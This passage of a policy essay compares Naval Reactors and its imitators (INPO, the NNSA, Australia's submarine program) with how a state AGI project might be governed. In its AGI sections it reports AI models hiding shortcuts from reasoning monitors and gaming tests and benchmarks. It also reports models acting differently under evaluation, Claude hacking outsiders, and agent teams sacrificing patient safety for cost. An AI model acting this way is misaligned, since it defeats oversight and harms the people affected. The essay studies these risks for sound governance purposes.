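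INPO cannot fine a company or close a plant, so it relies on embarrassment and financial pressure. Under Pate, the chief executives met every year and learned in front of one another whose plants INPO had graded well or badly. The industry's insurer also considered the grades when setting premiums.

This pressure was most severe at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. In March 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had criticized the plant's management for years. When the owner, Philadelphia Electric, proposed a recovery plan that INPO thought inadequate, Pate wrote to the company's leaders and directors that the plant was an embarrassment to the industry and the nation. The company's two top executives left soon afterward.

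But the case also shows that INPO relied heavily on the government to back up its demands, whereas Naval Reactors both sets demands and enforces them. INPO's complaints had achieved little until the NRC closed the plant, and Rees argues that the threat of federal action gave INPO's private pressure much of its force.

INPO also lacks most of the director's other powers. It doesn't design reactors, choose the people who run them or follow a plant from construction to disposal. It had to work with dozens of owners and many different designs. Some owners copied more of the Navy's approach on their own. The American Nuclear Society's *Looking back at coverage of TMI* reports that Philip Clark, who had worked for the Navy, ran the company responsible for Three Mile Island after the accident and drew on Rickover's philosophy in describing its response.

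American plants became much more reliable. In 1980 they produced less than 60 percent of the electricity they could have produced by running at full power all year. By the early 2000s the figure was about 90 percent, and it has stayed near there. The average reactor shut itself down unexpectedly about seven times in 1980 and less than once a year by the 2000s. Fewer sudden shutdowns are a good sign because each one tests the safety systems, though a plant that runs steadily isn't necessarily safe.

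It is hard to tell how much of this INPO caused. The NRC also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island. Later, some states made power companies compete, and stronger operators bought plants from weaker ones. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram estimated in 2012 that these two changes raised the output of the affected reactors by about 10 percent. They don't account for a good deal of the improvement, much of which came before the sales began, and INPO is a plausible cause of part of that remainder.

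INPO has also missed serious damage. In March 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that leaking acid had eaten a football-sized hole into the reactor's steel lid. Only a thin steel lining still held back the high-pressure water. Neither INPO's inspectors nor the NRC's had caught the damage, which had been growing for years.

Outsiders can't easily check INPO's judgment because it keeps its grades and inspection reports confidential. A public interest group sued to see reports that INPO had given the NRC, but in 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the NRC to withhold them. INPO argues, probably correctly, that people speak more frankly in private. The public has to rely on the NRC's separate inspections, though it has even less to rely on for naval reactors.

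### The agency built around Naval Reactors

The NNSA grew out of a spying scandal. In 1999, amid reports that China had stolen secrets from the weapons laboratories, President Clinton asked his Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, led by former senator Warren Rudman, to examine security at the Energy Department. *Science at Its Best, Security at Its Worst*, the board's report that June, concluded that the department was incapable of reforming itself and proposed moving the weapons work into either a semi-autonomous agency inside the department or a fully independent one.

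Congress chose the semi-autonomous agency in October. Naval Reactors was not the main template. The board's precedents for partial independence included much larger bodies, such as the National Security Agency in the Defense Department, and the board was mainly worried about security, not accidents. Still, the new agency and Naval Reactors both give one official control of a technical program and keep most of the department's other officials out of the chain of command.

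Congress put Naval Reactors inside the new NNSA and kept the office's existing powers, but did not give the NNSA's administrator the same advantages as the director of Naval Reactors. The administrator has no second post in another department. The legal qualification for the job is a background in national security, management and technical fields, which is much broader than experience in one technology. Congress also did not set a permanent fixed term for the administrator.

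The Clinton administration disliked the law and initially worked around it. When Clinton signed it, he directed the energy secretary, Bill Richardson, to do the administrator's job as well, and Richardson gave other NNSA posts to officials who already held similar jobs in the department. Rickover had used his two posts to gain independence from both employers, but these dual appointments removed the independence that Congress had just created. Congress banned the practice the next year.

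Congress also gave the first administrator, General John Gordon, a three-year term and allowed his removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. He left after about two years for a job at the White House. Later administrators did not have this protection. The energy secretary forced out Linton Brooks in 2007 over security lapses, and Lisa Gordon-Hagerty resigned in 2020 after clashing with a later energy secretary.

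The agency did not even fix the problem that had prompted its creation. In July 2012 three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences at the Y-12 plant in Tennessee and reached the building that stores highly enriched uranium. The same year, engineers working on a new uranium plant at Y-12 found that the equipment would not fit in the planned building. Enlarging the design added about half a billion dollars.

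Congress then appointed a panel led by Norman Augustine, a former head of Lockheed Martin, and Richard Mies, a retired admiral and submariner. In *A New Foundation for the Nuclear Enterprise* (2014), the panel judged that the reform had failed, at least as the government had carried it out. It found that presidents and Congress had given too little attention to the nuclear weapons program. The department and the NNSA had overlapping staffs, and many of these people could slow a decision without being responsible for the result. Officials also spent too much effort checking whether the laboratories followed detailed rules and too little judging whether their work was good. The panel treated Naval Reactors, in the same agency, as an example of good management.

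Surprisingly, it recommended putting the NNSA back under the energy secretary's direct control, with clearer authority for the agency's head, rather than making the agency more independent. Supporters of autonomy could reply that the NNSA had never really been autonomous, since the department's staff kept interfering. Congress left the agency semi-autonomous. A later review by two national academies found real progress, and the NNSA finished producing the B61-12 bomb in December 2024. Its large construction projects still tend to run late and over budget.

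The NNSA's record is strong evidence that separate legal status does little by itself. Naval Reactors already had its engineers, training and habits when Reagan's order protected it in 1982. The 1999 law, by contrast, gave separate status to an organization that critics had called dysfunctional.

### Australia starts from nothing

Australia is attempting the most direct copy, with Naval Reactors' help. Under AUKUS, the defense partnership it formed with Britain and the United States in 2021, it plans to buy at least three American Virginia-class submarines from the early 2030s and later build a new class designed with Britain. As of December 2026, it has no nuclear-powered submarines, and it has never had a nuclear power station.

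Australia is copying the training more faithfully than any other part of the model. Three Australian officers graduated from the US Navy's nuclear power school in South Carolina in July 2023. They then trained on a working reactor, as American officers do, before joining American submarines. More than 100 Australians had entered the American training system by 2025, and Australian shipyard workers are learning maintenance at Pearl Harbor. In 2024 Australian sailors helped an American crew repair USS Hawaii at a base near Perth, the first such maintenance on an American nuclear submarine in Australia.

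Australia is leaving out reactor design. Its partners will supply each reactor as a complete, welded unit with enough fuel for the life of the submarine. Australia therefore avoids much of the most dangerous work, including refueling, and doesn't have to enrich uranium. But it will have no equivalent of the Bettis and Knolls laboratories, so if a reactor behaves unexpectedly, Australian engineers will probably have to ask the Americans or the British why.

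Australian officials use "stewardship" to mean everything a country must do to own a reactor responsibly, from training crews to disposing of the fuel. Australia has agreed to deal with the spent fuel itself. It won't need a permanent site for it for many years and does not appear to have chosen one.

Australia's largest departure from the American model is dividing authority among three bodies. In the American program, one director does much of what these bodies do. The Australian Submarine Agency, created in July 2023, is responsible for acquiring the submarines, and the navy will operate them. The Australian Naval Nuclear Power Safety Regulator licenses the work and can inspect it. Parliament created the regulator in a 2024 law, and it began work in late 2025.

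This gives Australia a safety regulator that doesn't also design or buy reactors, which critics of Naval Reactors have long wanted. It isn't fully independent, because it reports to the defense minister, who is also responsible for the submarine program. Critics in the Australian parliament wanted it to be more independent. The new regulator will also have trouble finding experts, because Australia has so few, and may have to borrow them from the organizations it regulates or from the allies supplying the submarines.

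As an unusual check, a US law passed in December 2023 requires the president to certify before any sale that Australia can host and fully operate the submarines. This gives Naval Reactors a chance to assess Australia's readiness before the United States hands over a reactor. The certification is still a political decision, and a president who wanted the sale could be tempted to accept an optimistic assessment.

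Australia's nuclear submarine program has no safety record to assess yet. The hard part will come when Australians are responsible for their own submarine and no longer have Americans working alongside them.

### What the attempts have in common

None of the four gave one technically trained person long-term responsibility for everything from design to disposal, and each had a sensible reason. NASA's investigators thought that putting safety and schedule under the same managers had contributed to the loss of Columbia. The utilities were separate companies, and Australia wanted its regulator to be independent of the people buying the submarines. The energy secretary was unlikely to welcome a rival inside the department. It may also be very hard to create such a position all at once, rather than gradually as Rickover did.

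The attempts also suggest that people matter more than legal structure. INPO had little formal power but hired nuclear submariners and sent them to look at plants, and the plants got much better. The NNSA had a statute and a separate chain of command but inherited most of its staff and habits, and 15 years later a panel called it a failure. NASA was in between, with a sound procedure for dissent but too little engineering depth to support it. Four cases are too few to be sure, especially because the NRC backed INPO and the NNSA had a much broader job.

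People at Naval Reactors have repeatedly warned against this kind of borrowing. In 2003 Bowman told Congress, repeating Rickover's view, that the program's parts work only together. That year Bowman's deputy, Thomas Beckett, gave a milder warning to a federal nuclear safety board, saying that the program's lessons might not transfer to organizations with different missions, cultures, leadership or experience.

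INPO is good evidence against the strong version of Rickover's claim. It copied perhaps half of the program, without the legal protection, the single director or control over design, and still seems to have made civilian reactors safer. The evidence fits Beckett's version better. INPO used the same basic technology as the Navy, and its founders could tell from experience which of the Navy's practices a power station needed. But NASA had to guess which parts of a reactor program would suit a spacecraft, and it changed its mind within a year.

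## How does building AGI differ from running reactors?

Naval reactors and AGI are both dangerous, partly secret technologies in which one rare failure could outweigh years of good performance. But a state AGI effort would resemble Naval Reactors less than a civilian power station does, and probably less than NASA does. AI researchers can't yet state in numbers when their most capable models are operating safely, as nuclear engineers can for reactors, although they have some advantages that Rickover lacked.

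### Writing down what the system should do

A reactor crew works to written limits on temperature, pressure, water chemistry and other things it can measure. Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, has argued that AI developers should work similarly. In 2021 Achiam called the "wholesale rejection of safety best practices from other fields" one of the dumbest mistakes a group of very smart people had ever made. A year later Achiam imagined hundreds of pages of documentation setting out, for each use of an AI system, how it should behave and how much error is acceptable.

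Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who used to work as a physicist at an engineering firm, answers both remarks in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* His colleagues there built guidance systems for submarine-launched missiles and a sensor for a spacecraft that flew through the sun's outer atmosphere. They knew exactly what each device had to do and in what conditions, and they could predict its performance from the tolerances of its parts. They compared those predictions with large amounts of test data, and a mismatch showed them that they had missed something.

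Naval Reactors works in much the same way. Its scientists examine used reactor cores in Idaho and compare how they performed in the fleet with what the designers predicted. Houston told senators that without this work the program might have to restrict its ships when problems arose.

Byrnes doubts that anyone could write such a specification for AGI. Suppose someone asked an AGI to found and run a company the way Jeff Bezos did with Amazon. In 1994 nobody, including Bezos, could have specified how to run a modern cloud computing business, because the idea did not exist yet. Much of an AGI's value would come from doing things its owners had not thought of.

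Byrnes objects to the alternative of specifying only what the system must not do, such as break the law. The objection is that a capable system that obeys only the letter of its prohibitions will find loopholes, however long the list. If the system obeys their spirit, a long list adds little to "Don't do bad things", and nobody knows how to build a system that reliably obeys the spirit of its rules.

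Byrnes is probably too dismissive of long lists. Most Naval Reactors sailors mean well, but they still need detailed procedures to know things like the correct water chemistry. Written rules also let inspectors point out when someone breaks them. One commenter on the post noted that AI companies already write long specifications for their chatbots. Another recommended the engineer Nancy Leveson's methods, which specify the outcomes to avoid and the conditions that could lead to them.

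Achiam's approach seems to suit today's models better than the ones that worry Byrnes. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an Anthropic researcher writing as evhub (2025) judged most current language models "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about future ones.

An AGI may also have more in common with a reactor's crew than with the reactor. Naval Reactors has no complete specification for a good operator, so it interviews, trains and examines people, and tells them to stop when a procedure doesn't fit. Byrnes likewise expects a useful specification for AGI to describe its motivation or disposition more than its actions. The comparison isn't very reassuring, though, because people who knew what their inspectors wanted to see invented chemistry readings on USS Hampton and cheated on exams at Charleston.

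### Measuring whether it does it

Naval Reactors can report the radioactivity its ships release in curies, but there is no comparable unit for misalignment, meaning an AI model's pursuit of goals its developers did not intend. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic uses a chain of claims about likelihood to argue that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. Two of these claims are that severe, pervasive misalignment Anthropic doesn't know about is "very unlikely", and that catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

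METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) also gave a best guess that the risk was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

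The review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it but did neither. If the reviewers are right, the reassurance will weaken as models improve. Similarly, engineers can learn little about the safety of a larger reactor from one that is safe only because it is too small to melt its fuel.

Capabilities are hard to measure too. In June METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, and found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

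Google reported a different problem in October 2026. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to this written reasoning. Afterward the model mentioned its shortcuts less but did not take fewer of them.

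*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's longer safety report. Words related to cheating became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of cheating in its solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent at the start to 36.4 percent by the end. In a comparable run without the penalty on its reasoning, a model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the increase.

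This run was small and not part of any production model, so the size of the effect may not carry over. But anyone who watched only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving while it was getting worse. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. Naval Reactors keeps blame out of its first meeting after an event for a similar reason, which is that people who expect punishment for an honest account may stop giving one.

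Some kinds of misbehavior are easier to count, such as taking a shortcut to a high score instead of doing the task as intended. The security company Gray Swan tests how often AI agents do this. Rates for the 20 models on its public tracker range from 0.8 percent of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to *Google Gemini 3.8 Flash triche dans les tâches quotidiennes*. A difference that large is useful to anyone choosing a model.

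A low score on an alignment test is harder to interpret. A reactor valve behaves the same way whether or not an inspector is watching, but models may behave differently when they recognize a test, and Anthropic lists as a limitation of its report that they may do so more often than it believes. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but their training may simply have taught the models to game them. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to escape human control.

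### What an AI event report would record

Naval Reactors requires a report when a plant or its operators depart from normal conditions. An AI laboratory would first have to decide what is normal. Safeguard failures are the easiest events to define. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, August 2026) describes one that lasted 11 months. It would fit a naval report quite well because it has a clear fault, a duration and a count, much like the valve that leaked for two years on USS Houston.

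Recording the cause of an incident is harder when the model itself misbehaves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic wrote to Congress about incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders. Anthropic attributed them to a misconfiguration instead of "misaligned goals", and later walked back that explanation. A naval report could have listed both causes, as it does when a worn part fails and the operator responds badly. But nobody can yet examine a model's goals with much confidence, as investigators can with a worn part.

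| Item in a reactor event report | Possible AI equivalent | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| What departed from normal | An action outside the model's permissions, an unreported shortcut, or a safeguard that was off | Someone must define what the model was allowed to do |
| State of the plant | Model version, instructions, tools and a full log | Little, if the laboratory keeps its logs |
| The operators' accounts | The model's written reasoning | It may leave out what matters |
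| Causes: procedures, material, personnel or design | Setup, user instructions, training or the model's own aims | Several causes can produce the same behavior |
| Remedy, and a later check that it worked | A change in permissions or training, then new tests | Training may hide the behavior instead of removing it |

The AI report could be better than the naval one in one way, because a laboratory can rerun the same model from the same starting point hundreds of times to see how often it misbehaves, which a submarine crew can't do with a reactor. But if an AI laboratory reported faults as minor as the Navy's blown fuses and loose wires, there would be so many reports that it would probably need other AI models to read most of them, and those models might share the weaknesses of the model that caused the trouble.

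### Months instead of decades

Design work on the Columbia-class submarine began in fiscal year 2010, and construction of the first ship began in fiscal year 2021. METR published its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026, and its evaluation of Mythos 5.1 twelve weeks later. At that rate, a director with an eight-year term would see about 35 new models. Many would be modest updates, but someone would still have to judge whether each was safe.

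Outside reviewers have to work quickly too. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Mythos 5.1, although Anthropic also gave the reviewers scores on 212 benchmarks, an interview and answers to a questionnaire.

Written concurrence would probably be fast enough for the largest decisions. Naval Reactors took about 36 hours to evaluate an urgent circuit problem in 2003. A laboratory about to train a model for weeks or months could spare several days for its experts to review the plan and write down their objections.

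Concurrence would be harder to apply to the many smaller changes in between, especially as AI makes more of them. According to a critic's list that Mowshowitz reprints, Claude now "leads" 26 percent of AI development tasks at Anthropic. Rickover could read a copy of every outgoing letter because his engineers wrote at human speed. An AGI project's director would have to rely on samples, summaries or other AI models, and would lose some of the direct knowledge that made the copies useful.

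If AGI arrives within a few years, the first director might serve through the whole critical period in a single eight-year term, so choosing that person well would matter more than protecting the office for successors. The director's technical knowledge would also go out of date faster. The Navy kept using pressurized water reactors, so an engineer who joined Naval Reactors in 1978 still knew the basic technology in 2003, but an AI researcher who left the field in 2018 would have missed most of what matters now.

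Still, developers have some choice about the pace. Cotra reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their training to improve safety after misalignment incidents in 2026. Naval Reactors also sometimes moved quickly. The Nautilus got under way less than six and a half years after the Navy set up its nuclear power branch.

### Small failures and the worst one

AI developers have many more chances to learn from small failures than Naval Reactors does. If a model completes 30,000 independent tests without a failure, its developer can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate in those conditions is below 1 in 10,000. A laboratory might do this in days, whereas Naval Reactors would need more than 230 years to reach the same bound for reactor accidents. But if people gave the model ten million tasks a day, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean 1,000 failures daily. The bound also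 might not hold if real use differed from the tests.

The case for studying minor cheating by AI models is much like the case for the Navy's triangle of problems. Both treat small failures as signs of larger ones, as does the headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. This view is reasonable if small and large failures have the same causes. Where the causes differ, a good record on small failures can mislead, as BP's low injury rate did before the Texas City explosion.

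Byrnes thinks the causes may well differ for AGI. Safe tests of a nuclear weapon at a tenth and then a fifth of its yield would not settle whether the full weapon might ignite the atmosphere. Many AI researchers expect progress gradual enough for developers to find and fix problems along the way. Byrnes replies that even gradual progress would eventually lead to millions of fast, capable systems working together in the world, and that no safe test could reproduce those conditions.

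The worst outcomes also differ in how reversible they are. A reactor meltdown in a harbor could kill people, contaminate the area for decades and close ports to American ships, but the damage would have limits. The Soviet navy kept operating after it ruined several reactors.

Most AI failures are easier to undo than a reactor accident. A developer can quickly withdraw a bad model and restore the previous one. But an AGI that had copied itself widely, or gained enough power to resist correction, might be impossible to withdraw. Anthropic's report assesses irreversible threats separately from reversible ones largely for this reason.

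People disagree widely about how likely such a loss of control is. Someone who considers it nearly impossible could reasonably find the Navy's precautions excessive for AI, while someone who takes it seriously may find them too weak, because they rely on the organization surviving its mistakes and being able to correct them.

### Rivals and experts

Naval Reactors has never had a domestic competitor. Its main foreign rival, the Soviet navy, first ran a submarine on nuclear power in July 1958, three and a half years after the Nautilus. AI developers have much shorter leads. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) argues that if Anthropic planned to pause and use its lead for safety work, it would probably have less than a month.

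Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends staying at the frontier in a reply that Mowshowitz reprints. He argues that a company can raise the whole industry's standards by showing how to build AI responsibly, and that this works far better if the company is among the leaders. This may be true, but it also gives every safety-minded company a reason to keep racing.

A state AGI effort could reduce the rivalry among American companies by bringing them together, but it would still have foreign rivals. Competition with the Soviet Union did not stop Rickover from insisting on large safety margins. But he was ahead, and the Soviet navy took more risks as it tried to catch up. Being ahead probably makes caution easier, though two fleets are not much evidence.

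Rivalry also restricts what experts can tell one another. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Naval Reactors keeps its designs secret too, but it reports a fault on one submarine to its other ships and sites.

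In the late 1940s the government owned the country's reactors and employed or paid most of the people who understood them. The leading AI experts now work for private companies, so a state effort would begin with less knowledge than the firms it had to supervise. It could catch up, since Rickover's group also had to learn about reactors from others at Oak Ridge. But Rickover soon controlled much of the money for reactor work, which gave companies a strong reason to teach his engineers. AI companies have many other customers, so they would have less reason to teach the state's engineers.

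Some of the expertise may also lie in the AI. Anthropic's report includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. Such reviews could find errors that people miss, but a misaligned model might have reason to overlook some of them. Naval Reactors has never faced this problem, because reactors don't give advice about their own safety.

### Reactors were untried once too

The comparison so far is partly unfair because it sets a mature reactor program beside a young AI industry. When the Atomic Energy Commission created its Naval Reactors Branch in 1949, no reactor had yet powered anything of practical use. Engineers did not know what years of heat and radiation would do to many of the materials. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb that August. Rickover wanted to be first, and the foreword to Duncan's book describes him pushing American industry to its technical limit.

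Rickover's group dealt with much of the uncertainty by building a full-size version of the Nautilus plant in the Idaho desert. They put it inside a section of submarine hull, with a tank of water around the reactor compartment to imitate the sea. The equipment had to fit as it would on the ship, so the engineers could not use a pump or a shield too large for a submarine.

The shipyard in Connecticut laid the keel of the Nautilus in June 1952, before the prototype reactor in Idaho first sustained a chain reaction on March 30, 1953. The ship's own reactor did not do so until 21 months later. In that time, engineers ran the prototype at high power for about 100 hours, long enough to simulate a submerged Atlantic crossing, and the ship's first crew learned to operate the plant there.

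According to the same foreword, Rickover also ordered finished installations ripped out on suspicion that something was wrong. In September 1954, a small steam pipe burst on the Nautilus at the pier. The shipyard found that it had used the wrong kind of pipe and could not be sure where else it had done so. It replaced all the suspect piping, even though this delayed a ship that Rickover badly wanted to get to sea.

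This history supports Achiam more than Byrnes. The program began without a complete specification or a long track record, and its engineers worked out many of the requirements by building the plant, testing it hard and correcting the problems they found. An AI laboratory can do something similar, and it can test an exact copy of the model it plans to release.

Byrnes objects that the conditions in testing would not match those in real use. Water, steel and uranium follow the same physical laws in Idaho as in the Atlantic, and the engineers knew enough physics to judge which differences mattered. An identical copy of an AI model may behave differently once it has real power, or once it detects that it is not being tested. Nobody yet knows how to predict this, and a larger test site would not provide that knowledge.

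The desert also limited the harm an engineering mistake could do. The SL-1 explosion, on the same site, killed three people but endangered no city. AI developers seek similar protection by testing models on isolated computers. The incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders suggest that this isolation can fail through an ordinary setup error, and a model that reaches the internet can affect people anywhere.

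## Which features could a state AGI effort copy?

A state AGI effort could copy much of Naval Reactors' daily routine without a new law, since a director can order written concurrence or sign a fixed-fee contract. Legal protection for the office would require an act of Congress and would probably do less for safety than the routine would.

| Feature | What would create it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
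| Dual authority | Statute | Copy only if the project needs both departments |
| Fixed term with joint removal | Statute | Copy with a shorter term, but don't rely on it |
| Technically qualified head | Statute | Copy, and give someone the job of checking |
| Order frozen by statute | Order, then statute | Freeze a few duties and leave the details open |
| Responsibility from design to retirement | Statute or order | Copy for the project's own models |
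| Expert government staff | Management, with money and pay rules from Congress | Copy first |
| Written concurrence and recorded dissent | Management, with a minimum in statute | Copy for large decisions |
| Event reporting to the top | Management, with a statutory duty for serious events | Copy, and send reports outside too |
| Contracts without speed bonuses | Contract | Copy, though it removes only part of the pressure |

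### The director's position

Rickover's posts in the Navy and the AEC were partly a bargaining tool. According to Yang, if the AEC refused him something, he could answer that it was a priority for the Navy, and vice versa. A statute could give the head of an AGI project the same advantage. In War on the Rocks, McLemore and Jimenez suggested a signed memorandum between two military offices for the Navy's AI program. A memorandum would be quicker than a statute, but either office could later withdraw from it.

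Dual authority requires two departments that each have something the project needs. The Energy Department has laboratories, supercomputers and long experience with secret work. The Commerce Department has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models for the government. Pairing Energy with the Pentagon would be closer to the naval program, but the Pentagon would probably want the strongest model as soon as possible, and Commerce has more reason to think about civilian users. The arrangement fails if the director follows whichever department has the looser rules. A statute could prevent that by making the stricter rule apply.

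An eight-year term looks too long for the director of an AGI effort, because new models appear so quickly that the director's knowledge could become outdated. A six-year term would reduce that risk and still preserve some continuity, since any term longer than four years includes at least one presidential election.

Joint removal works only if firing the director would be politically damaging. That may be true for an admiral who has friends in Congress and a fleet that depends on the program, but the director of a new office would have neither. The rule could also protect a bad director when only one secretary has noticed the problem.

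A requirement that the leader be technically qualified is easy to enact but harder to define. Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton heads the White House's new AI body, the Super Intelligence Force, which also includes the vice president and the Treasury secretary (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Clayton is a lawyer who used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission. His background may suit a body that oversees companies' promises, but someone who decides whether to continue a training run has to be able to follow the engineers' arguments.

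People agree much less about what counts as expertise in AI risk than in reactor safety. Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse's *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of basic concepts in catastrophic risk, so a long list of publications is not enough to show that a candidate is qualified. The paper points to the law that set up the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which requires "respected experts" in nuclear safety. The National Academy of Sciences keeps a list of suitable people to help the president choose. A similar list for AI would give someone the job of judging candidates, which Order 12344 doesn't. Many of the best candidates will have worked for an AI company or own shares in one, so the law should require them to sell any shares they hold.

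### What to fix in law

When President Reagan issued Executive Order 12344, the program had more than 33 years of practice, so Congress knew what it was protecting. An AGI project would have no such history, so a law fixing its first arrangements would be based on guesses. If Congress required a particular test before every release and later models learned to recognize it, the project would still have to run the test, and officials might go on treating a pass as proof of safety.

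Congress could avoid this by requiring a written safety review before each large training run and letting experts set and revise the thresholds. An expiry date would force Congress to reconsider the law, but it would also let opponents end the protection by doing nothing. It seems safer to schedule a vote and keep the law in force if Congress rejects a change.

The same law should assign responsibility for a model from design to retirement. That responsibility would have to begin before the model exists because, as Hastings-Woodhouse argues, a model could escape or a thief could steal its weights before training is finished. Retiring a model would mean ending access to it and destroying its weights or locking them away.

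This assumes that the project controls every copy, but nobody can retire a model that a foreign government has stolen. It would also fail if private companies owned some stages of the work and each party thought another was responsible, as happened at SL-1. So the director should answer for everything the project builds, but not for private models that the project can't control.

### People and contracts

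Expert staff should come first, because without them a director can't judge what contractors report. Rickover had to train his experts. Yang writes that Rickover had his engineers and officers draw up plans for 854 hours of study, or 16 hours a week for about a year. He also worked with MIT on a master's degree in nuclear engineering, and with Oak Ridge on a one-year course that soon graduated about 100 people a year. Westinghouse, General Electric and the shipyards sent students too, so he was also training people he would later supervise.

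The history of zirconium, a metal that protects reactor fuel, shows the effect on contractors. By 1949 the world had produced only about a shoebox of pure zirconium. The AEC left production to ordinary contracts, and a year later its manufacturers were still slow to produce good metal. Rickover then got permission to have Bettis make it under his own engineers' supervision, and he opened the work to bids only after the process worked. Westinghouse answered "Rickover made us do it" when the Navy secretary asked how it had done this.

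A state AGI effort would find it harder to keep such people, because leading AI companies pay their best researchers many times a federal salary. McLemore and Jimenez thought the Navy could compete only by training its own experts and giving them interesting problems, along with special pay like the bonuses for nuclear-trained sailors. For an AGI project, Congress would probably have to allow much higher pay than that. The project could also aim for a few hundred strong engineers and evaluators, about as many people as work at Naval Reactors' headquarters, and leave much of the other work to contractors. If it couldn't keep even those few hundred, it would be responsible for a system it didn't understand well enough to certify, as NASA was with Starliner.

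A fixed fee would be the easiest feature to copy, since officials only have to write it into a contract. But it would work only if the contractor cared mainly about the fee. The companies that ran Bettis and Knolls had few other uses for a submarine reactor, but an AI company could use what it learned from a state project in its own products, and its investors would reward it for being first. The contract should also restrict staff bonuses and shares that pay out when a model launches.

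### Concurrence and reports

A director could introduce written concurrence in the first week, but it only works if reviewers have their own knowledge of the subject and can object without losing their jobs. The usual failure is that reviewers sign whatever arrives. A new failure could occur if every reviewer relied on the same AI model to read the proposal, because extra signatures would then add little assurance.

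Hastings-Woodhouse prefers the NRC's process for handling dissent to that of Naval Reactors, where objectors argue their case before the director. At the NRC, a panel of three, ideally experts from outside the objector's chain of command, reviews the case. Her version would let objectors stay anonymous by having a representative speak for them, and would let them appeal.

She would also change the whistleblower law, which protects contractors who report "a substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. Such a danger is hard to demonstrate when the risk is as disputed as losing control of an AI, so she suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

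Her design goes further than concurrence, because any member of the technical staff could stop a training run at once through a single duty officer. The project would keep that officer away from the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. Longer pauses would need approval from more senior people. She concedes that a saboteur could abuse this power, but an hour-long false alarm does little harm compared with the accident it might prevent.

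For event reporting, she proposes regular reports, plus extra ones whenever the computing power behind a model grows by a set amount or a model shows a capability on a prepared list. The threshold for a report would be well below that for a pause. For emergencies, she recommends a system like CRITIC, which the US government set up in 1959 for urgent intelligence. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical news took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

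*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) says the Force has already told AI companies to report incidents. Reporting works only if staff are honest and the director is competent to assess what they report. It fails if staff expect punishment or the director gets too many trivial reports. A state project should also improve on Naval Reactors by sending its serious reports to someone outside the office.

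### Teams of AI agents

AI agents would do much of an AGI project's work, and they too can leave a problem for someone else. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight coders, all running on the same Claude model. In one task, the agents wrote software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but it could not do both.

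Teams of agents tended to give up more safety to save money than single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the detection rate for sepsis cases was about 59 percentage points lower in software written by teams than in software written by a single agent. The teams tested the finished system less often and were less likely to try to fix harm when they found it.

Telling every coder to take personal responsibility for safety did not close the gap, and neither did requiring coders to report concerns to the manager. Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, helped much more. The researchers estimate that this raised the share of cases caught by 26 percentage points across the five models they tested, about as much as using a single agent. Adding a written safety specification from the manager brought the gain to 32 points and worked more consistently than the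 lead alone, which was less reliable with two of the models.

These results fit Rickover's belief in one responsible person better than they fit mainstreamed safety. But they are weak evidence of how people would behave, because a line in an AI agent's instructions is a poor imitation of an engineer's years of training. Srinivasan and colleagues also tested only Claude models, and the gap for Mythos Preview was only 3 points on a different task, recommending news articles. Still, a project could start naming a lead agent immediately and with almost no effort, provided that people also check the lead's work.

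### A short charter

The charter below adapts sections 2, 3, 5 and 9 of Order 12344, in that order, from the text in the U.S. Code. It is written as if Congress had enacted it, so a president could not revoke it alone.

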